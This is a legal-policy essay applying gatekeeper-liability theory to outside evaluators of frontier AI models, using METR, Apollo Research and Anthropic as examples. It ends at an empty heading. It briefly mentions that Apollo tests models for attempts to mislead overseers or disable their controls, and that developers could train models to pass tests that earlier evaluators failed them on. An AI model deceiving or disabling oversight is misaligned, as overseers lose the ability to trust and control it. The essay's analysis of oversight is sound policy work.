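# Whether AI evaluators meet the conditions for effective gatekeeper liability

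## What gatekeeper liability requires and who evaluates AI models

Gatekeeper liability is the legal liability of a third party for failing to prevent someone else's wrongdoing. The standard example is an auditor who approves accounts that a company's managers have falsified. The law can punish the auditor as well as the managers. Reinier Kraakman, a professor at Harvard Law School, gave the idea its best-known form in 1986, and legal scholars have since applied it to banks, law firms, credit rating agencies and internet platforms. It could in principle extend to organizations that test frontier AI models (the most capable of their day) for dangerous abilities before release. Whether it would deter wrongdoing there depends on how closely those organizations resemble auditors.

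### Why the law punishes someone other than the wrongdoer

In the United States, a publicly traded company must obtain a certified accountant's signature before it releases its annual report (Van Loo 2020, *The New Gatekeepers*). Suppose a company's managers have recorded sales that never took place. If the auditor refuses to sign, the company has no valid report to file, and the fraud stalls before investors can act on the false figures. The auditor can refuse without proving anything in court or accusing anyone in public.

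Auditors are also easier to deter than managers. Managers may stand to make a fortune from an inflated share price, or to lose their jobs if the truth comes out, while the auditor earns a fee, so a penalty too small to deter them may well deter the auditor. *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026) argues that gatekeepers usually have less to gain from misconduct than their clients and more to lose, because misconduct for one client risks the reputation they rely on with all their clients.

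Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, defined gatekeeper liability as liability on private parties "who are able to disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation from wrongdoers". A whistleblower, by contrast, discloses wrongdoing to an authority or the public. An auditor can block a filing directly by refusing to cooperate, whereas a disclosure stops nothing until somebody else acts on it, though it also works where the whistleblower has nothing that the wrongdoer needs. The literature does not always make this distinction. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, lists the whistleblower among the roles that Kraakman thought a gatekeeper could play, along with the "bouncer", who turns away bad customers on simple criteria, and the "chaperone", who monitors a client closely over a long relationship. The narrower usage, which excludes whistleblowers, is better for asking whether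 an AI evaluator is a gatekeeper, since an organization may be well placed to report a danger but have no means of blocking it.

### Kraakman's four conditions

Kraakman did not think the law should penalize every third party who might have prevented a wrong. He set four conditions, which Zittrain quotes from page 61 of the 1986 article. In plain words:

1. The misconduct is serious, and workable penalties on the wrongdoer do not deter it enough.
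2. Gatekeepers lack sufficient private incentives to prevent it.
3. Gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever alternatives the market offers.
4. Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect it at reasonable cost.

The condition about direct penalties comes from the economics of deterrence, which *An Analysis of Precaution-Taking Behavior* (Huang, 2023) uses to explain why gatekeepers exist. A rational offender compares the gain from an offense with the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. Someone who expects to gain $10 million and has a one-in-ten chance of being caught will stop only if the penalty exceeds $100 million. The state can raise the fine at almost no cost, but many offenders are judgment-proof, meaning they cannot pay the damages or fines a court could order. A $100 million fine means little to someone who owns $1 million.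 The state must then spend more on prisons or detection. A gatekeeper who sees the misconduct early may be able to detect it at a lower cost.

Online defamation in the 1990s fits this pattern. Zittrain recounts that the people who posted libels were often hard to find and too poor to be worth suing, so plaintiffs sued the services that carried the posts. CompuServe won its case in 1991 because the court believed it could not screen what its users uploaded. Prodigy, which advertised itself as a family service and did screen, lost the decisive argument in 1995 when the court treated it as a publisher, responsible for content.

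The case for gatekeeper liability is weak where direct penalties work. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, argues that gatekeeper liability is justified only if, together with the liability of individuals and firms, it deters wrongdoing at lower cost than the alternatives. It adds that the necessary conditions are numerous and hard to establish. Kraakman reasoned in the same way in 1984, two years before his gatekeeper article. He described a "gatekeeper strategy" for cases in which a company's own liability falls short, for instance because the company has too few assets, and the law extends liability to outside directors and accountants to make up some of the difference.

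The next condition concerns private incentives, which consist mostly of reputation. *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?* (Partnoy, 2001) illustrates the trade-off with a gatekeeper that vouches for a security at $50 when it is worth $25. The gatekeeper may earn a higher fee or more business, but it loses investors' trust once they discover the true value. If that loss always exceeded the gain, gatekeepers would behave well without legal pressure. Langenbucher collects the reasons why it often doesn't: investors may never learn that a gatekeeper failed, one client's fees may be worth more than a good reputation, and an individual partner can prosper by pleasing management even if the firm suffers for it later. Advocates of stricter liability cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis as their main example. Several laws had requirements that relied on the agencies' ratings,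 so issuers needed a rating whether or not investors trusted it. Partnoy, writing seven years before the crisis, called such legally created demand a "regulatory license" and argued that it allows a gatekeeper to let its reputation decline without losing much.

The secondary literature disagrees about this condition. Huang reduces Kraakman's list to three requirements (efficacy, cost and incentive) and explains the last by saying that gatekeepers "must already have gatekeeping incentives", since motivated gatekeepers cost less public money to discipline. Kraakman's original condition, "missing or inadequate private gatekeeping incentives", is nearly the opposite. His wording shows that he considered a shortage of incentives part of the reason for imposing liability. His version also makes more sense, because a penalty doesn't change the conduct of an auditor who would refuse to sign anyway.

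Huang's version probably comes from conflating two questions that Kraakman's article discusses close together. The first is who would enforce willingly and at low cost, and an existing motive, such as a reputation to protect, helps there. The second is whether the law needs to add a threat, which it does only if existing motives are too weak. An auditor can meet both conditions if it cares about its reputation, but not enough to turn down its largest client. For AI evaluators, weak incentives to be strict would therefore count in favor of liability on this condition alone, and a spotless record of strictness would count against it.

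For AI, the most important requirement is that gatekeepers can and will prevent the wrong whatever the wrongdoer's alternatives. An auditor with the power to refuse may be unwilling to use it, and an honest auditor may refuse without preventing the wrong. In *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, an encyclopedia entry that looks back on his earlier articles, Kraakman (1998) calls the power to withhold goods, services or other help the gatekeeper's chief tool. He says that for intentional misconduct its value depends largely on how easily wrongdoers can "contract around honest gatekeepers". They can do this through bypass, which means going ahead without a gatekeeper, or replacement, which means dropping a strict gatekeeper for a more lenient one.

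Banks show how wrongdoers can replace one gatekeeper with another. The law requires banks to guard against money laundering, and a large bank that fears a penalty can refuse a suspicious customer. Huang describes how some of those customers then take their money to smaller payment firms, so the bank protects itself but the laundering continues. Huang also argues that competition can make every bank stricter than society would want, because each gains by pushing risky customers onto the others, while poor and undocumented customers lose access to accounts altogether. Strict gatekeepers can therefore stop wrongdoers only if the wrongdoers need one of them and all of them apply roughly the same standard.

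The last condition is that gatekeepers can detect misconduct at reasonable cost. The threat of liability can make them look harder, but it doesn't make well-hidden misconduct less expensive to find. Partnoy gives an example in a footnote. Managers of Aurora Foods, an American food company, allegedly manipulated its financial statements and fooled the PricewaterhouseCoopers auditors by disabling their accounting software and creating a second set of books. Any gatekeeper would have had to spend a great deal to uncover this. Partnoy concludes that spending money beforehand to find such a fraud, or afterwards to decide whether the auditors were to blame, would do society almost no good.

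Kraakman also considered the burden of gatekeeper liability on innocent people. A gatekeeper who faces heavy liability and cannot tell honest clients from dishonest ones will charge all of them more. Huang, citing the legal scholar Assaf Hamdani, notes that the honest clients may leave first, increasing the share of dishonest clients in the market.

### Strict liability and negligence

Under strict liability, a gatekeeper pays when the wrong occurs, however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care.

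Scholars of financial gatekeepers have debated strict liability and negligence for a quarter of a century. Partnoy favors a form of strict liability, because a defense of reasonable care encourages gatekeepers to spend money on looking careful and leads to expensive court disputes about whether they were. Under his scheme, a gatekeeper would agree in advance to cover a percentage of what the company pays for securities fraud, with a legal minimum of perhaps between one and five percent. A gatekeeper that agreed to ten percent would pay $10 million of a $100 million settlement. According to Langenbucher, others would keep negligence and supplement it with public oversight. They have auditors in mind, whom regulators already supervise closely, whereas supporters of strict liability think mainly of rating agencies.

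The choice between strict liability and negligence also depends on the size of the gatekeeper's assets. Kraakman reports an argument by the economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell that negligence can give a poorly funded party a stronger reason to be careful. Their argument concerned employees, but the same reasoning applies to a small organization. Suppose an organization with $10 million in assets could make a mistake that causes $1 billion of harm, and an extra $0.8 million of testing would cut the chance of that harm from ten percent to five. Under strict liability, the organization can lose at most its $10 million, so the testing saves it an expected $0.5 million, which is less than the testing costs. Under negligence, the same testing removes its liability altogether, which saves it an expected $1 million, more than the testing costs. The testing is worthwhile for society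 under either rule because it reduces the expected harm by $50 million.

Liability can also discourage a gatekeeper from looking for misconduct. Kraakman writes that when companies monitor their own employees under strict liability, monitoring deters some misconduct but also turns up evidence that makes the company more likely to have to pay, so some companies will monitor too little. The natural remedy is a negligence rule that penalizes poor monitoring, but such a rule can discourage checking when it attaches responsibility to those who chose to check. Zittrain notes that the court in the Prodigy case conceded that the service might now prefer to screen less so that it would count as a mere distributor. An organization that tests AI models voluntarily could stop testing for the same reason.

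### Who evaluates AI models

In this report, a developer is a company that trains and releases frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. An evaluator is an organization outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its safety claims. Developers also test their own models, usually at much greater length, but their internal teams are not third parties because they are part of the potential wrongdoer.

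Two nonprofit research groups did much to establish the practice. METR, in Berkeley, California, measures what a model can do on its own. It gives the model software and research tasks, times skilled people on the same tasks, and reports the task length, measured in human working time, at which the model succeeds about half the time. METR grew out of a team at the Alignment Research Center that tested GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023. Apollo Research, founded in London, focuses on deception. Its staff put a model in situations where its instructions conflict with its overseers' wishes, and watch for attempts to mislead the overseers or switch off their controls. Apollo ran such tests on OpenAI's o1 before its full release in December 2024.

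Governments also evaluate AI models. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation the same year. The two jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in 2024. State institutes can draw on government knowledge of weapons and hacking that a private group may not have, but they do not fit Kraakman's definition, which covers private parties. A government body with the power to stop a release would be a licensing authority, and holding it liable for damages over a bad decision raises questions about suing the state that Kraakman's conditions do not address.

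Commercial firms also evaluate AI models. Some are young and specialized, like the security company Irregular, which has tested models for their usefulness in cyberattacks. Others are large accounting firms, which have begun to sell "AI audits"; Langenbucher cites a report that PwC is the furthest along. Her paper covers frontier testing as well as everyone else who helps companies monitor, validate or certify compliance with AI laws. She divides them into established auditors, new entrants and publicly accredited bodies. According to a summary on the Oxford Law Blogs (2026), the established firms bring reputational capital and regulatory expertise from their older business. The accredited group includes the European Union's notified bodies, which member states accredit to assess whether products meet EU requirements. Under the EU's AI Act, they assess certain high-risk systems but not frontier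 models as such.

An evaluator usually produces a test report. In it, the evaluator states which version of the model it examined and with what access, describes the tasks, gives the scores and telling examples of the model's behavior, and offers some judgment of what they mean for safety. The developer may include a summary in its system card, the document on capabilities and risks that accompanies a new model, and the evaluator may publish a longer account. Evaluators also review safety cases, in which a developer sets out its argument and evidence that a model is safe enough to use.

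Evaluators test a model late in its development. The developer first trains the model on a very large body of text and other data, then trains it to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Near the end of this second stage, the developer gives evaluators access to a nearly finished version, often through an online connection that lets them send requests without holding a copy of the model. Testing may last days or weeks. The evaluator sends its findings to the developer, which decides whether to release the model, change it or add safeguards. An embedded evaluator, whose staff work inside the developer with access close to an employee's, can see more of this process, and sooner. Earlier access matters because developers use new models internally before releasing them to the public, and a test timed for the public release comes too late to prevent harm in the meantime.

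### The auditor's signature and the test report

An AI evaluator's role resembles an auditor's, with the developer as the client and the test report in place of the auditor's signature. In both cases, an outsider with specialist skills examines something the public cannot inspect, and people who have never met the outsider rely on the result. Laby (2006), in *Differentiating Gatekeepers*, calls the auditor of a public company the archetypal independent gatekeeper, in contrast to the lawyer, whose job is to advance the client's ends. He quotes the US Supreme Court, which in 1984 described the auditor as a "public watchdog" who owes complete fidelity to the public trust. Evaluators would mostly accept that description of what they are trying to do.

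An auditor's signature has force because the law makes the annual report depend on it. By contrast, most testing of frontier models is voluntary, and a developer that receives no report can generally still release its model. Partnoy complains that legal scholars are vague about which gate a gatekeeper keeps, and reads Kraakman as saying that the gate is the certification without which the wrongdoing cannot proceed. It is not clear that AI testing has such a gate. An evaluator can withhold its name and its good opinion, but how much a developer needs them depends on customers, investors and regulators, and may differ from one developer to another.

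Test reports also differ from audit opinions. An auditor applies a body of accounting rules and concludes that the accounts fairly present the company's position. An evaluator may report that a model completed a third of a set of hacking tasks without judging whether that makes it too dangerous to release. Without an agreed threshold for that danger, a court would struggle to decide when an evaluator had wrongly passed a model. Accounts also describe a year that is over, whereas an evaluator tries to predict what a model will do when millions of people use it, sometimes from tests on a version that the developer later changes. In this respect evaluators are more like securities analysts, whom Laby also counts as gatekeepers and whose predictions are frequently wrong.

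Gatekeeper liability presupposes some misconduct to prevent, but an AI developer may not have committed any. Publishing false accounts is illegal, whereas releasing a model that later proves dangerous may break no law at the time. The person who does the damage may also be a user unknown to both the developer and the evaluator. How far gatekeeper liability reaches evaluators therefore depends on what the law forbids developers to do.

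A company may still have power over its outside auditor when a regulator requires the audit. In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Facebook to hire an outside auditor to certify its compliance with a privacy settlement. Van Loo observes that the auditor's main sanction was to refuse to sign the report sent to the Commission every two years, and nothing in the order prevented Facebook from then hiring a different auditor. An AI developer that chooses its own evaluators can also replace them, and it controls by contract how much access they have to the model.

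## The view that AI evaluators cannot act as gatekeepers

One argument against treating AI evaluators as gatekeepers is that developers are allowed to release a model that no evaluator has approved. A law that made evaluators liable for approving dangerous models would therefore punish evaluators without preventing the release of those models. A leading developer may also have thousands of times the assets of the nonprofit that tests its models, so a legislature that wants to deter a dangerous release can threaten the developer with liability directly.

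### Developers can do without an evaluator

Katja Langenbucher, a law professor at Goethe University Frankfurt, finds that most AI gatekeepers sell an optional service. A company can hire an outside firm to check its compliance with AI laws or leave the work to its own staff. She concludes that because the company has this choice, a gatekeeper gains no leverage by withholding its cooperation. The company can usually choose its gatekeeper, too.

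Even the EU's AI Act, which she considers the most comprehensive AI law, leaves most of these choices to companies. Lawmakers originally wanted notified bodies to check high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers. They settled for self-assessment as the general rule, partly to avoid rushing member states into setting up enough notified bodies. For certain products that already needed an outside safety assessment, such as some machinery, toys and medical devices, that assessment must now also cover the Act's requirements. Other high-risk systems need a notified body only for certain biometric uses, such as facial recognition, and only where official technical standards do not exist or the company has not fully applied them. The company can then generally choose any notified body available in its member state, except that a public supervisor does the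 notified body's work for police, immigration and asylum authorities.

No federal law in the United States requires an AI gatekeeper. The main exception Langenbucher identifies is a city law, New York's Local Law 144, which requires employers that use automated hiring tools to get a bias audit from an independent auditor. But the auditor needs no license or other credential, so an employer who dislikes one auditor's methods can look for another.

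None of these rules makes the release of a frontier model depend on an outside evaluator. Apollo Research (2026) refers to "the current voluntary access paradigm", in which evaluators see what developers agree to show them. METR has been wary of calling itself an auditor. In a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it said that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything or to be providing meaningful oversight, and it called its early work on GPT-4 and Claude informal pilots. METR has since taken on more ambitious assessments, but it still describes its purpose as helping the public, governments and companies make informed decisions, which makes it an adviser whose advice developers can ignore.

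Langenbucher expects investors to press companies towards outside checks. But a developer can weigh that pressure against the cost of a delay, whereas a company that needs an auditor's signature has no such choice.

### Access that the developer can withdraw

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier developer commit to hosting embedded evaluators. He named METR as an example, compared such evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, and said Anthropic would host them without waiting for its competitors. SE Gyges (2026) replied in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not do what a bank supervisor does.

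Gyges complains that METR is too close to Anthropic, is too small, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. The essay treats the last complaint as the least serious, but it matters most for gatekeeper liability. Gyges writes that METR's staff know they can "simply be kicked out" if they displease their host. Gyges compares METR with bank supervisors, and overstates the supervisors' power a little by crediting them with sending bankers to prison, which takes a prosecutor and a court. But supervisors can order a bank to stop a dangerous practice, and the bank cannot remove them by ending an agreement.

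The complaint about closeness rests partly on METR's own disclosures that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of them. METR refuses cash from developers but accepts free use of their models for research, which Gyges values at millions of dollars. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's recent funding through a RAND Corporation program to Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges concedes that there is no proof anyone intended the money for METR from the start.

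These ties might make an evaluator reluctant to refuse, and liability could in principle correct that. But liability would not give the evaluator the power to stop a release, and a developer that can dismiss its evaluator could do so in response to a refusal.

Gyges complains that Anthropic could have signed a legal agreement giving a real auditor enforceable powers. This implies that a developer could create a veto over release by contract, without any new law. But the developer and the evaluator could agree to cancel the veto, and competitors would not have to sign such a contract, so it would restrain the developers who least need it.

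METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on work inside the company and published less than two months after the essay, examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the details could help other developers. METR was free to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material, and it published its highest-level conclusions about risk without restriction. It could therefore speak more openly than an evaluator that feared expulsion might, but its right to publish conclusions did not give it the power to block a release.

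### A simple model of what liability could block

Suppose a developer wants to release a dangerous model, and the law makes every evaluator liable for approving one. Call *v* the chance that the release depends on an evaluator's approval, *r* the chance that a liable evaluator refuses, and *n* the number of evaluators the developer can try. The developer needs only one approval. Liability therefore blocks the release only if approval matters and every evaluator refuses:

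chance that liability blocks the release = *v* × *r*ⁿ

If *v* is 0, the result is 0 however strict the evaluators are. Even if a legislature raised damages until every evaluator refused, the developer would still release the model. On Langenbucher's account of optional gatekeepers, frontier testing is close to this case.

If the law instead made approval compulsory, *v* would be 1, and the result would depend on how strict the evaluators were and how many of them the developer could approach:

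| Chance that each evaluator refuses | 1 evaluator | 5 evaluators | 10 evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.03 | under 0.01 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

If ten evaluators each refuse a dangerous model nine times in ten, at least one of them will still approve it about two times in three. To match the protection of one such evaluator alone, each of the ten would have to refuse 99 times in 100. A law for frontier models that copied New York City's hiring rule would have this weakness, because it would require an audit without limiting the number of auditors.

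The formula assumes that refusals are independent, meaning that one evaluator's refusal doesn't change the probability that the next will refuse. Real refusals would probably tend to occur together, because evaluators test the same model, often with similar methods, and a danger obvious to one may be obvious to all. If they always agreed, the chance of blocking the release would stay at 0.90 whether the developer could try one evaluator or ten.

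Clustering makes the model too pessimistic, but averaging across evaluators that differ in strictness can make it too optimistic. If four evaluators each refuse 99 times in 100 and a fifth refuses only 20 times in 100, the average refusal rate is 83 percent. If all five refused at that rate, the chance that they would all refuse a developer would be about 0.40. The true figure is 0.19, because a developer refused by the first four can still go to the fifth. A developer may also learn from each refusal which tests its AI model fails, and train the model to pass them before approaching the next evaluator.

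Tuch's *Multiple Gatekeepers* (2010) deals with a related problem in securities law, where several gatekeepers work on one transaction and dividing the work leaves gaps between them. Tuch suggests reforms that would compel them to cooperate. If AI evaluators had to tell one another which models they had rejected, a developer would find it harder to present a rejected model as untested.

The formula also overstates what liability achieves, since some evaluators would refuse without any legal threat. Suppose an evaluator refuses a dangerous model 70 percent of the time without liability and 90 percent of the time with it. With one evaluator, liability raises the chance of blocking the release by 20 percentage points. With five, the chance that all refuse rises from 17 to 59 percent, a gain of 42 points, and with ten it rises from 3 to 35 percent, a gain of 32. Competition among evaluators weakens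 the protection, but it can also increase liability's effect, because without liability a developer who shops around almost always finds someone to approve the model. The freedom to replace an evaluator is thus a weaker argument against liability than the freedom to bypass evaluators altogether, since liability adds nothing where approval does not matter.

### Whether penalties on the developer fall short

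Even if the law gave evaluators the power to block a release, Kraakman's condition about direct penalties would still require a reason to pursue them as well as the developer. Andrew Tuch, writing for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, argues that gatekeeper liability must deter wrongdoing at lower cost than the alternatives. He calls this difficult, if not impossible, to establish to the satisfaction of policymakers who are wary of new liability. Tuch supports a proposal in the same article for gatekeepers to report their suspicions to regulators, but his test still puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to sue evaluators.

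Cost considerations favor holding the developer liable, because it trained the model, holds the records of how the model behaved, and can postpone the release without asking anyone. An evaluator usually has only partial access for a short time. Langenbucher argues that this limited access keeps an AI gatekeeper from being the "cheapest cost avoider", the economists' term for whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. Some lawmakers have already targeted developers. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, requires large frontier developers to adopt safety protocols and lets the state's attorney general bring civil actions against them.

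The usual reason for holding a third party liable is that the wrongdoer is judgment-proof. Gilles (2006) explains in *The Judgment-Proof Society* that people who cause harm negligently must pay from their own assets unless they have bought enough insurance, and that liability insurance almost never covers intentional wrongs.

Anthropic is far from judgment-proof. It described its finances in its October 2026 *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, which US companies file before offering shares to the public. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. METR is much smaller. ProPublica's page of METR's tax data, *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, shows 2024 revenue of $13.6 million, expenses of $8.2 million and net assets of $5.4 million.

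Anthropic's cash was about 24,000 times METR's net assets. The figures are almost two years apart, and METR has received more money since, but even if its net assets had grown tenfold, the ratio would be 2,400 to one. Cash on hand may also overstate what Anthropic could pay, because it has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, and people injured by its models might have to compete with its suppliers for whatever money was left. Anthropic could still pay an award of $10 billion, while METR, on its 2024 figures, could not pay $10 million.

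In most third-party lawsuits, by contrast, the wrongdoer is poor and the plaintiff sues a richer bystander. *Deep Pocket Jurisprudence* (Schwartz, 2017) criticizes courts that stretch the law to reach an innocent party because the actual wrongdoer cannot pay. Schwartz is a defense lawyer with an interest in the matter, but the pattern does exist. For example, the French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone and later went into liquidation. Patients then sued TÜV Rheinland, the large German testing company that had served as the manufacturer's notified body.

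Langenbucher recounts that one plaintiff accused TÜV Rheinland of making no unannounced inspections and of overlooking delivery notes and invoices that would have exposed the fraud. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that TÜV Rheinland could rely on the manufacturer's documents. French courts found it negligent over the same conduct and opened the way to compensation for thousands of women. The French lawsuits reached a company that could pay when the manufacturer could not. A lawsuit against METR instead of Anthropic would target an evaluator that could not pay when the developer could.

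The best reply is that the harm from an AI catastrophe could exceed even a large developer's assets. If a released model helped someone start a pandemic that caused $1 trillion of harm, Anthropic's $131 billion would cover about 13 percent of it. Liability would deter the company too little, because it could lose only a fraction of the harm it risked causing. Kraakman's condition about direct penalties would then hold even for one of the richest developers.

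A poorer evaluator cannot fill that gap, as METR's entire net assets would add about 0.0005 percent to the compensation. It might still help with deterrence, since a gatekeeper only has to expect to lose more than it gains by approving. Whether it does depends on how likely the catastrophe looks. Suppose an evaluator with $5.4 million has already found a danger and thinks there is a one-in-ten chance of disaster. Approving the model would expose it to an expected loss of $540,000, while it would lose very little by refusing. The threat of liability could well persuade it to refuse, though the refusal would matter only if the developer needed its approval.

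Liability does much less to make the evaluator search for a danger it has not yet found. Suppose a $1 trillion catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening, and a $1 million test would reliably detect the danger in time to remove it. The expected harm is $1 billion, so the test is well worth its cost to society. It is also worth the cost to a developer with $131 billion to lose, whose expected loss is $131 million. But the evaluator's expected loss is only $5,400, so it would not pay for the test under strict liability. A negligence rule would not help, because taking care would still save the evaluator at most $5,400. Direct liability under-deters the developer in this example, but the developer's incentive to search is still about 24,000 times as strong as the evaluator's.

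Insurance could raise the amount an evaluator has at stake. The EU's AI Act requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance unless their member state takes on the liability. Langenbucher thinks this cover is more likely meant for claims by the companies they certify than for claims by injured outsiders. At the same odds of one in a thousand, $1 billion of cover for a single model would cost at least $1 million, roughly an eighth of METR's spending in 2024. The evaluator would need someone else to pay, most plausibly the developer, which could buy the same cover for itself. A legislature worried about damage exceeding a developer's assets can instead require the developer to insure, which would give the insurer its own reason to ask for tests.

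If one of the large accounting firms approved a powerful model from a small company with little money, the evaluator would be richer than the developer, and the usual reason for third-party liability would apply. The argument from wealth is therefore strongest when a small nonprofit evaluates a very rich developer's model, which is the most common arrangement in frontier testing.

### Whether evaluators already have reason to be strict

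Kraakman also required that gatekeepers lack sufficient private incentives to prevent the wrong. Commercial AI auditors probably meet this condition. Eckstein and Shapira's *Compliance Gatekeepers* (2024) studies the outside firms that companies hire to check their compliance with the law. These firms rarely face lawsuits, even after enormous failures, and the corporate insiders who choose them do not always want a strict firm, because strictness can hinder profitable rule-breaking. Langenbucher warns that new AI auditing firms, which have no reputation to lose, may find it rational to win customers with overly favorable certificates.

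The answer is less clear for a nonprofit like METR. Contributions made up 99.7 percent of its revenue in 2024, and it reported no income from selling services, so it would not lose a fee by refusing to endorse a model. Its staff also joined an organization whose stated purpose is to find out whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI systems. METR needs continued access to the models, which gives it some reason to stay on good terms with developers, but the threat of liability is less necessary for an evaluator that already wants to find dangers.

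METR's lack of fees also undermines the economic case for strict liability. In the standard theory, as Langenbucher describes it, a liable gatekeeper charges each client according to the expected cost of the client's misconduct, and risky clients eventually find the price too high. An evaluator that charges nothing cannot discourage risky clients through its prices. Some supporters of strict liability would cap it at an amount linked to client fees, but a cap set as a multiple of fees would be zero for METR.

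*Gatekeeper Liability* (Hamdani, 2003) describes a trade-off between the incentives that liability creates and the harm it can do to the market in which gatekeepers work. In frontier testing, that harm could come quickly. A commercial auditor facing ruinous claims can raise its prices, while a nonprofit can ask its donors to pay the damages or, because testing is voluntary, stop testing models. If the careful nonprofits left first, developers would have fewer evaluators to choose from, and a larger share of those remaining would be lenient.

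## The view that evaluators have influence without a veto

A developer that is legally free to release a model may still lose money by releasing it without an evaluator's support. A large customer may refuse to buy, or an insurer may charge more. If such losses are big enough, the release depends on the evaluator for commercial reasons. The chance *v* that approval matters is then above zero, so the threat of liability for the evaluator can affect whether the model is released.

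### A favorable report as a signal

A hospital that buys access to an AI model cannot judge how often the model will fail or how easily someone could misuse it. The developer knows more but has a strong incentive to make the model sound safe. A favorable report from an outsider helps the hospital if dangerous models are less likely to get one. Economists call such evidence a signal because a good seller can obtain it more easily than a bad one. Langenbucher expects AI companies to seek outside checks for this reason even where no law requires them. She adds that the signal is stronger when the gatekeeper has more reputation to lose.

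A simple example shows what a missing report could cost. Suppose half of all models are safe and half are dangerous. Customers would pay $100 for a safe model but only $20 for a dangerous one, because they expect the dangerous one to do them $80 of harm. If they cannot tell the two apart, they pay the average, $60. Now suppose evaluators endorse some of the safe models and none of the dangerous ones. An endorsed model sells for $100, while the price of the others falls because fewer of them are safe:

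| Share of safe models that evaluators endorse | Chance that a model without an endorsement is safe | Price of a model without an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | $60 |
| 10% | 47% | $58 |
| 50% | 33% | $47 |
| 90% | 9% | $27 |
| 100% | 0% | $20 |

If releasing and running a model costs $30, the developer of a dangerous model still makes a profit when evaluators endorse half of the safe models, and loses money only when they endorse more than about 86 percent. An evaluator's refusal therefore costs the developer little while endorsements are rare, because customers have no strong reason to think worse of a model without one. It could become very expensive once nearly every careful developer has an endorsement.

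The example assumes that customers believe the evaluators. In *Market Lessons for Gatekeepers* (1998), Stephen Choi, an American law professor, proposed that gatekeepers earn that belief by choosing how much liability to accept and letting the market judge them by their choice. Suppose an evaluator promises to pay $1 million whenever a model it endorsed turns out to have a fault that its tests should have caught. A careful evaluator that expects to miss such a fault in one of every 100 endorsements would expect to pay an average of $10,000 per endorsement, while a careless one that expects to miss 30 would expect to pay $300,000. The careful evaluator can afford the promise and the careless one probably can't, so the promise helps customers tell them apart.

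Partnoy's scheme also lets a gatekeeper choose its liability, as a percentage of its client's payouts, but adds a legal minimum. Choi's proposal is difficult for a small nonprofit because nobody will believe a promise to pay more than the nonprofit owns. METR could credibly stake $1 million on a report, but not an amount that is large compared with the damage a frontier model might do.

### What a developer loses when an evaluator declines

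Business customers probably exert the most pressure. Companies that buy online software often ask the seller for a SOC 2 report, in which an outside accountant describes and tests the seller's controls over areas like data security. No general law requires the report, but a seller without one can lose the contract. Banks and hospitals could ask for a similar report on AI models, and a developer whose evaluator declined to issue one would then lose those sales. Individual consumers exert less pressure. Langenbucher notes that a company may find it cheaper to sell them a poor product and pay for the occasional lawsuit than to hire a gatekeeper.

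Investors also know much less than the company does, and they would take an evaluator's refusal to endorse a model as a warning of lawsuits or a future ban. Investors have the most influence when a developer needs money. A refusal just before a share sale could substantially lower the price, but it would matter less to a company with as much cash as Anthropic. However, investors gain from a risky release that goes well and can lose no more than they invested if it goes badly.

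In product-liability cases, a developer may need the evaluator's documentation to defend itself. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. As Langenbucher explains, courts can presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the injured person would find either excessively difficult to prove. Thorough documentation, which an outside evaluator can help produce, gives the manufacturer a better chance of rebutting the presumption. The manufacturer may also be able to recover some of its losses from the evaluator.

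A developer whose evaluator declines loses this help, and a written refusal could be worse than no evaluation, because an injured person's lawyer could use it to show that the developer had been warned. That gives an evaluator considerable influence once it has started work. It also gives a cautious developer a reason not to invite a strict evaluator, especially if a lenient one would produce documents that look almost as good in court.

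Langenbucher writes that insurers might insist on outside gatekeepers to reduce their own exposure. An insurer could refuse cover or charge more if an evaluator declined. Some of the necessary insurance already exists. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil 2026) reports that the reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and that underwriters at Lloyd's of London back policies against losses from chatbot errors. But a rich developer can go without insurance and pay claims itself.

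Public reputation can also affect a developer through its staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how he uses recruitment to spread safety practices. When candidates join Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He claims that those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei has an obvious stake in this account and gives no figures. The mechanism is still plausible, because the best researchers often have several job offers and may care about dangers to people who will never use the model. It is less clear that they would turn down an employer because METR had declined to endorse its latest release.

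Langenbucher explains these pressures by giving reasons why companies might want outside checks, but does not measure how much a refusal harms them. The pressures also depend on people hearing about the refusal, and developers have some control over what evaluators publish.

### Public pledges to accept outside evaluation

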